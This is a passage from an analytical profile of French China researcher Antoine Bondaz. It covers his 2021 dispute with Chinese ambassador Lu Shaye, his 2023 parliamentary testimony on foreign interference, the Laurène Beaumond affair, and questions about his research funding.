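Bondaz's own account does not mention the kiss. In his 2023 testimony and in an interview with the Indian newspaper The Sunday Guardian, *'China's hyper-aggression aimed at domestic audience, to seek legitimacy for CCP'*, he said he had simply argued that the embassy was free to criticise the senators' visit but not to tell them to stay at home. He told the deputies that the embassy had insulted him for pointing out that the French government agreed with him.

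Two days after his first tweet, the government said it agreed with him. But the embassy's complaint that he provoked it is partly true, because its insult came after his taunt about trolls. The provocation was slight, though. Bondaz was joking in his own name, and the embassy, which speaks for a state, could have ignored him or explained again why it objected to the visit.

Bondaz calls Lu's demand an "injunction", which is also a little strong for a letter that urged Richard to cancel. But MERICS reported that the embassy later warned that China would retaliate if the senators went, and a request backed by a threat is much closer to what Bondaz was objecting to.

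His claim that nobody challenged his research is better supported. The embassy and Global Times mocked his manners, his motives and his standing as an expert, but did not dispute any of his findings. Chinese media then claimed that he had never been to China and could not speak Chinese. He answered with a photograph of himself at what he called the heart of the Chinese Communist Party, and pointed to the Chinese sources in his thesis. An article signed "Laurène Beaumond" also quoted him as saying things he denies saying.

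### Did an ambassador insult a researcher for the first time?

Bondaz told the deputies that no Chinese ambassador had ever directly insulted a researcher before. That claim depends partly on whether Lu wrote the tweet, which appeared on the embassy's account and not under his name. Bondaz says he never accused Lu of writing it, but that Lu later admitted responsibility in an interview with Thinkerview, a French online channel.

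The evidence for the admission is Bondaz's testimony, which he gave under oath. It concerned a public interview, so anyone could have exposed a false account. The testimony also fits what Lu told the newspaper L'Opinion in June 2021. According to Apple Daily's *Fighting off 'mad dogs' is key to wolf warrior diplomacy* (2021), Lu said he was proud to be called a wolf warrior and that such diplomats "confront mad dogs".

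Abuse by Chinese diplomats was not new. The name "wolf warrior" comes from two patriotic action films released in 2015 and 2017, and Brugier dates the aggressive tone to about 2016. Hanck (2021) opens her master's thesis, *La diplomatie Twitter de la Chine*, with the insult to Bondaz and says it was not an isolated case. She says the ambassador to Suriname and the consul general in Calcutta had also posted abrupt or abusive messages. These examples show how common the style had become, but not that an ambassador had previously used it against a scholar.

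Lingua Sinica's *Chinese Embassy in France*, a profile of the mission, calls the episode an "unprecedented personal attack on an academic", but doesn't compare it with earlier cases. Bondaz may well be right, although it would be hard to prove that no Chinese ambassador had done this before. His claim is narrow, since he acknowledged that people had tried to discredit researchers before and that online trolls had threatened them. The Chinese government had already responded to Zenz's work on Xinjiang with furious rebukes.

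The sanctions of 22 March affected researchers more seriously than any tweet. They barred Zenz and Björn Jerdén, the director of a Swedish centre on China, from entering China, along with their families, and also targeted the whole of MERICS. Jerdén called sanctions on scholars unprecedented but unsurprising, according to Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021). One of the sanctioned researchers had already lost an invitation to speak at a European conference.

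### An audience at home

Brugier, a China researcher at IRSEM, asks why the Party puts up with a style that makes China less popular. She cites polls in which 70% of French respondents viewed China unfavourably, up from 49% five years earlier. She argues that the wolf warriors' real audience is the Chinese public. Twitter is blocked in China, but Chinese media and social networks translate the quarrels and pass them on. The diplomats appear to be standing up to countries that once humiliated China, which strengthens the Party's claim to rule. The Global Times article fits this description, with its question about whether French radicals think they are still living in the world of a hundred years ago.

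Bondaz had given much the same explanation in The Sunday Guardian two weeks before Brugier's study appeared, although he was not sure that "wolf warrior" was a good term. He thought the authorities wanted to persuade the Chinese population that the West was hostile to them and that only the Party could help. In June Lu more or less confirmed this when he told the Chinese news site Guancha that a diplomat should be judged by whether people in China, not foreigners, were happy with his work.

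But many Chinese diplomats did not behave like this. MERICS found the embassy in Sweden similarly combative, while those in Germany, Poland and Brussels got on better with their hosts. Hanck points out that even the wolf warriors mostly post conventional messages about culture, scenery and cooperation. Bondaz attributes the Paris embassy's tone mainly to Lu's own choices.

Lu was a counsellor at the Paris embassy from 2001 to 2003, then ambassador to Senegal, head of the foreign ministry's Africa department and a vice-mayor of Wuhan, according to Le Cercle des économistes' *Shaye LU*. Bondaz says Lu later ran a research centre attached to the Party's central foreign affairs office, which put him close to policymakers. As ambassador to Canada in January 2019, Lu accused Canadians of "white supremacy" for demanding the release of two compatriots held in China. He moved to Paris that summer.

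The French government had already summoned Lu once, in April 2020. The embassy had been publishing anonymous articles on the pandemic, and *Diplomatie chinoise de l'esprit combattant au loup guerrier* (Julienne and Hanck, 2021) lists five from that spring. In one, the embassy falsely alleged that nursing-home staff had abandoned their posts and left residents to die of hunger and disease. Bondaz says he was the first on social media to denounce Lu's remarks about the pandemic, so the two men had clashed long before the dispute over Richard's trip.

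### The senators go to Taiwan, and Lu is promoted

Richard and his colleagues went to Taiwan from 4 to 11 October 2021, later than planned. He met President Tsai Ing-wen and told her that Taiwan's office in Paris was doing a very good job "in representing your country", according to DW's *China condemns French senator who called Taiwan a 'country'* (2021). The Chinese government was furious that he had called Taiwan a country. The embassy's campaign failed to stop the visit and gave it far more publicity than the earlier visits.

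Lu did not change his manner. Later that month, in *We courteously call on the Chinese Ambassador to Paris* (2021), the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) appealed to him to stop his "impassioned rants against journalists". In the summer of 2022, he said on three French news channels that the Taiwanese would need "re-education". According to Bondaz, he compared this to civics lessons in French schools. Bondaz nevertheless opposed keeping Lu off television and wanted interviewers to challenge him instead.

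Lu went further in April 2023, a few weeks after Bondaz testified. According to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, he told the channel LCI that Crimea was originally Russian and that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law. This offended several EU member states, and the Chinese foreign ministry had to say that it respected the sovereignty of those countries.

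Bondaz told the deputies that Lu's attack on him had completely backfired. The attack did backfire in France, but it does not seem to have harmed Lu's career. In February 2025 the Chinese government made him its special representative for European affairs, responsible for consultations with European countries and EU institutions (Ruggi 2025, *China in Europe*). Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, took the appointment as a sign of "inflexibility on everything that matters". He said European diplomats feared that any meeting with Lu would turn into an ideological confrontation.

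## What part does he play in French debate about China?

Much of Bondaz's public work is correcting how French people talk about China. He does this on television, on Twitter and before parliamentary committees. By 2023 people often told him he was too visible, and he replied that hardly anyone else in France worked on the subject.

His television work includes the talk show *C dans l'air*, where he answered the embassy's first insult in March 2021. He has also discussed French policy on Taiwan in the GTI Insights podcast *A Conversation with Antoine Bondaz on France's Cross-Strait Strategy*. According to RAS-NSA, he has appeared before the French Senate, the Canadian House of Commons and the OECD. He tries to teach on Twitter, but he admitted to the Assemblée nationale that he sometimes provokes people there to get a subject discussed, which he regards as a normal part of using the platform.

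His latest datable appearances came after his move to the European Commission, and both were for specialists. Bruegel links him to the final conference of China Horizons, a research consortium, on 14 October 2025, and he gave an online talk for JIIA six days later. Two events are too few to show that he has withdrawn from French media. But an adviser at the Commission has little freedom to taunt an embassy on Twitter, and people who work there must generally notify the Commission before they publish anything about EU business.

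### Influence and interference

Bondaz made his fullest statement on the French debate on 29 March 2023, when he testified to the inquiry into foreign interference. He had not asked for a closed hearing, but the committee held one so that nobody could use footage of his testimony against him.

He began by distinguishing influence from interference. He said every foreign official he meets, whether German, Swiss, Chinese or American, is trying to influence him, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Governments want others to understand their position, and the French foreign ministry openly practises "influence diplomacy" too.

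Bondaz's main example of interference was concealment, though he did not give a one-sentence definition of the term. Some of the "diplomats" who approach researchers are intelligence officers, including officers from allied countries, and a young researcher often cannot tell. They may want information that isn't secret, such as how French parties get on with each other or how a ministry reaches a decision, which is common knowledge in Paris but valuable abroad. Researchers can legally talk about such things, so each one has to decide what to hold back.

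A 2024 French Senate inquiry distinguished influence from interference much as Bondaz does, treating interference as a concealed way of seeking influence. But Bondaz also objects to some things done openly. Ambassador Lu Shaye published his own letter to Senator Richard, and Bondaz condemned it because Lu was telling a senator what to do. Bondaz also used the word "interference" when discussing Lu's remarks on French television about re-educating the Taiwanese. Those remarks were offensive, but an ambassador who gives his opinion on air is exerting influence openly. Bondaz's distinction is useful for spies and hidden money, but he applies it loosely to Lu.

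### The words people use

Bondaz objects to the terms "rebel province" and "reunification" because a foreign government can shape a debate by getting people to use its vocabulary, as well as by keeping a subject out of the debate. He said that French journalists sometimes check facts but rarely examine vocabulary, and that most people who repeat Chinese terms do so in good faith.

One of them was Manuel Bompard, a leader of the left-wing party La France insoumise, who had referred to China's "peace plan" for Ukraine. When Bondaz told him it was not a peace plan, Bompard sent him an article from a Strasbourg newspaper that used the same phrase. Bondaz acknowledged that much of the press had made the same mistake. He had a point about the document, which the Chinese government had titled a "position" and which proposed no terms for a settlement.

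Bondaz accuses Taiwan's government, as well as China's, of wanting silence. He said Taiwan would rather foreigners did not discuss its labour law or its treatment of foreign minorities. South Koreans sometimes expect him to change his analysis when their government changes, but he says he doesn't.

### Publicity as a defence

Bondaz thinks the best defence is to make things public, because publicity bothers China's leaders most. He is less worried about people who defend China openly. The committee asked him about Maxime Vivas, a French writer whose book dismissing reports about the Uyghurs won praise from China's foreign minister. Bondaz took him for a sincere anti-American and doubted that he was a paid agent. He thought Vivas had no effect on French opinion but was useful for persuading the Chinese public that their country had friends abroad.

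He was similarly relaxed about the Confucius Institutes, Chinese-sponsored language and culture centres, at least in Paris, where anyone can learn Chinese somewhere else. He worried more about those in medium-sized towns, where students may have no alternative, and about institutes that start introducing local companies to Chinese partners. The Sénat's *Annexe II*, the English summary of a report on foreign influence in universities, counted 17 institutes in France, mainly in medium-sized university towns, and gave a shortage of Chinese classes as one reason for their location.

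He said Chinese diplomats will publicise a lunch with a parliamentary friendship group but keep quiet about their one-to-one meetings. He would never criticise a deputy for meeting Lu, provided people knew about it. He had no opinion on whether deputies should have to declare every such meeting.

The French state was not very open either. Former prime minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin had been France's special representative for economic diplomacy with China, and Bondaz had complained for years that Raffarin repeated Chinese talking points. Ten days before the hearing, Bondaz asked the president's diplomatic advisers about it. They told him that Raffarin no longer held the title, a change nobody had announced.

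Researchers have since exposed more of China's influence operations, as he wanted. He had praised IRSEM's *Chinese Influence Operations*, a study of some 650 pages first published in October 2021. IRSEM followed it with *Baybridge. Anatomy of a chinese information influence ecosystem* (2025), on an online network. But according to Intelligence Online's *L'offensive européenne de la Chine via les "think-tanks" et sociétés savantes* (2026), China still uses a cluster of pseudo-institutions and academic links to pass its talking points to European governments and the EU.

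### Jobs and trade

Bondaz also uses statistics to correct assumptions about China's weight in the French economy. He told the deputies that Chinese investment had created 8,000 jobs in France over the previous five years, about as many as Belgian investment. Citing Business France, the state agency that promotes foreign investment, he said that between 2017 and 2021 Swiss companies had created more jobs than Chinese ones, German companies three times as many, and American companies four to five times as many.

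Shortly before President Macron's state visit to Beijing, Bondaz complained that the press had published almost nothing on the basic facts of France's trade with China. He put France's deficit with China at €50 billion, up from €30 billion five years earlier. Even so, France traded less with China than with Germany.

The job figures weaken the idea that France depends on Chinese investors. But they are a poor measure of the risk that concerns him most, that Chinese companies acquire sensitive technology, because a buyer can do that without hiring many people.

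These numbers are several years old, and the job comparison in particular may be out of date. The trade imbalance has become one of Europe's main grievances with China. The Business Times' *Europe tries to take on China without launching a new trade war* (2026) put the EU's deficit with China at more than €1 billion a day in June 2026, or over €365 billion a year. That figure covers all member states, so it does not show whether France's own deficit is still near €50 billion.

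### The Beaumond affair

Bondaz's own attempt at exposure in 2021 only partly succeeded. China's state media had been courting French readers for some time, and EU DisinfoLab's *French-Language Chinese State Media* (2020) had analysed their strategies and social media accounts. On 28 March 2021 the French website of CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, published an article rejecting reports of concentration camps, genocide and forced labour in Xinjiang. It described the writer, Laurène Beaumond, as an independent journalist who had worked in several Paris newsrooms and lived in Beijing for almost seven years.

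Bondaz says he became suspicious when another article under that name misquoted him. He looked up her other work and found that it repeated the Chinese government's language word for word. He then said publicly that nobody had heard of her and that no journalist had that name. Nadège Rolland, another French China specialist, raised the doubt first, according to Marco Respinti, who runs Bitter Winter, a religious liberty magazine very hostile to the Chinese government.

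On 31 March Le Monde reported that the commission that issues French press cards had no record of her, under that name or as a pseudonym. CGTN replied the next day, falsely, that she had confirmed writing under her real name. On 2 April Sébastien Falletti, Le Figaro's correspondent in Beijing, reported that he had spoken to the author, a Frenchwoman in her forties who was using a pseudonym.

She had presented for the French channel of China's state television and had lived in Beijing from 2011 to 2017, according to Apple Daily's *French ‘robot’ journalist backing China’s Xinjiang narrative* (2021). She said she had written the whole article and offered it to CGTN herself. She knew Xinjiang from trips between 2011 and 2016 with her then husband, who came from the region. The mass detentions began in 2017, so what she saw on those trips could not disprove them. She regretted the title, which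 accused others of a "tyranny" of fake news, because she had not done a proper journalistic investigation.

Chinese state media used the fact that she existed against Le Monde and Bondaz. On CGTN's website, the British commentator Fowdy (2021) attacked Le Monde's report. Global Times' *Le Monde owes an apology for accusing Chinese state media* (2021) quoted Bondaz as saying that "this fake journalist" was welcome to interview him, then quoted Zheng Ruolin, a veteran Chinese journalist, as saying that Bondaz and Le Monde had both lied.

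Bondaz was right that the name was false and that there was no record of it in French journalism. He was wrong if "fake journalist" meant that China had invented her. Two years later he told the deputies that her existence was irrelevant. The important points, he said, were that the Chinese authorities had paid a Frenchwoman to spread their message and that she had never been a journalist.

Both of those claims need qualifying. She told Le Figaro that CGTN was not her main source of income, which suggests that it did pay her, but the article was her idea. She had also studied journalism and presented programmes on Chinese state television, so "never a journalist" is harsh. The better criticism is that CGTN described her as independent without mentioning her past work for state television. That is an example of the hidden influence Bondaz warns about, though a less dramatic one than inventing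 a reporter.

### Is China different?

Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy from La France insoumise, told Bondaz that he saw nothing unique to China in these attempts at influence, since companies and friendly states also lobby and try to shape debate. He mentioned American scholarships that bring officers of the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, to Harvard. He thought people objected to Chinese influence because they disagreed with China's aims, and he asked whether the real difference was that China refused to respect international law.

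Bondaz did not address the question about law. He pointed first to resources, saying China's Ministry of State Security had about twenty times as many staff as the DGSE. The ministry also does security work inside China, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in foreign intelligence.

Next he described how well China coordinates the people working for it abroad, including through its embassies, and how it reaches Chinese students and the diaspora. The Party does this through its United Front department, which is now very active in Chinese communities abroad. Bondaz said that a company close to the Party publishes *Nouvelles d'Europe*, the main Chinese-language newspaper in France. He thought the state should either ban the newspaper, since China allows no equivalent, or make sure its readers had other sources, for instance by giving more money to the Chinese service of the public radio station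 RFI.

Finally, he said that China's government wants to discredit liberal democracy and prevent discussion of certain subjects, which is different from trying to make people think well of a country, as Germany or Brazil might.

When another deputy pressed him on the same point, Bondaz conceded that no method of interference is unique to China. He said he hated cultural explanations, and that all countries do much the same things with more or less skill. He also said the United States spends $60 billion a year on intelligence, more than France's whole military budget. Resources therefore do not set China apart from France's most powerful ally. He has said that Taiwan, too, has subjects it would like foreigners to avoid.

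Bondaz had already given his best answer to Saintoul's question earlier in the hearing. He said that the German government will not launch a public campaign to discredit a researcher who criticises its coalition, but that the Chinese authorities may. He had been the target of such a campaign himself.

Bondaz had no evidence that the Chinese embassy had openly interfered in a French election, and thought that French rules on political funding helped prevent it. He contrasted this with Canada, where he said China had a proven strategy to get the Liberal Party elected. A Canadian public inquiry later confirmed that China had tried to interfere, but found that its attempts had not changed which party governed.

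He was equally cautious about North Korea. The committee's chairman cited a Senate official, arrested over his links with the country, as a rare proven case of interference. Bondaz replied that the courts had dropped the case, and that the man had been in charge of the Senate's gardens.

### Who pays him?

Bondaz believes a think tank must declare all foreign money, whether from Korea, the United States, Germany, Russia or China. He objects to conferences in Paris that an embassy has secretly helped to fund or whose titles copy a foreign government's slogans. He would not object to the German embassy openly paying a German speaker's travel costs.

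The main test of this rule is the Korea Foundation's co-funding of his Korea programme. He won the money in an open competition. He says the foundation does not choose his subjects or guests and cannot read his work before he publishes it. If it asked him for a conference on the islands that South Korea and Japan both claim, he would refuse, because he thinks the dispute does not concern France.

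Declaring the money does not remove his dependence on it. Bondaz said neither France nor the EU funded his work on Korea, and he called the foundation "a very interesting lever of influence". In his favour, he was already urging France to invest heavily in relations with South Korea in 2013, years before he ran the programme. He also criticised Seoul for closing the Kaesong industrial park, which shows he was willing to disagree with a South Korean government, although he published that criticism before he joined the FRS.

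French ministries give him more work, because they buy studies from the FRS. RAS-NSA adds that he advises public and private companies but does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any of these companies has an interest in what he writes about China.

It is also unclear who funds the Taiwan programme he directs, as his published biographies do not say. This does not mean that the money comes from Taipei. But by his own standard, the source should be as easy to find as the Korea Foundation's contribution, especially since he argues for closer ties with Taiwan and has accepted an official invitation there.

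### Too few specialists

Bondaz said he could count the people writing about China in French think tanks on one hand. By comparison, MERICS had twenty-five researchers on contemporary China, with substantial support from the Mercator Foundation, and a centre in Stockholm had twelve. The Stockholm centre is probably the Swedish National China Centre, which is part of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, according to the institute's *Chinese Influence Operations and a “Machiavellian Moment” in Sweden?*.

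He traced Sweden's interest to two shocks. China had imprisoned Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen born in China, and its ambassador to Sweden had said that China offered its friends wine and its enemies a shotgun. He thought people in France were more aware of the problem but had done less to build up knowledge. The country had excellent scholars of Chinese history, society and culture, but almost nobody who studied Chinese politics.

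Bondaz exaggerated a little when he said that there was nobody at the FRS when he arrived. Ifri's *Marc Julienne* shows that Julienne, another specialist on China's security policy, worked at the FRS for four years before moving to Ifri in 2020, and Bondaz was there by 2018. He may have meant that he had no team. France does, however, have a broader shortage of Asia specialists. La Vie des idées (2023) put Asia's share of French theses and academic posts in the humanities and social sciences at 2–3%, although almost 60% of the world's people live there.

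As with doctoral grants, Bondaz objected to how France spent its research money more than to the amount. His example was the French research institute in Hong Kong, which was studying eighteenth-century Chinese finance. He said that three good people in three think tanks end up doing much the same work, when together they could divide up the subject. He also complained that EU projects can spread €3 million a year over so many institutes that none builds any expertise. He would rather give €1 million to one small group.

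The intelligence services also study China but do not publish their work, so it cannot inform public debate. Bondaz wanted deputies to hear from researchers regularly, as American politicians do. The US State Department has invited him to brief future ambassadors on the Indo-Pacific, and he could not imagine the French foreign ministry asking a foreigner to do the same.

Specialists outside China are also losing the Chinese colleagues who used to help them. Intelligence Online's *Pékin coupe les fonds à ses chercheurs et surveille leurs échanges* (November 2026) reported that many Chinese researchers had lost their places in state-funded programmes overnight and without explanation, and that the authorities were monitoring their contacts with foreigners. France will have to rely more on people who can work from Chinese texts. If Bondaz's 2023 count of these people was correct, France lost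 a good part of them when he left for the Commission.
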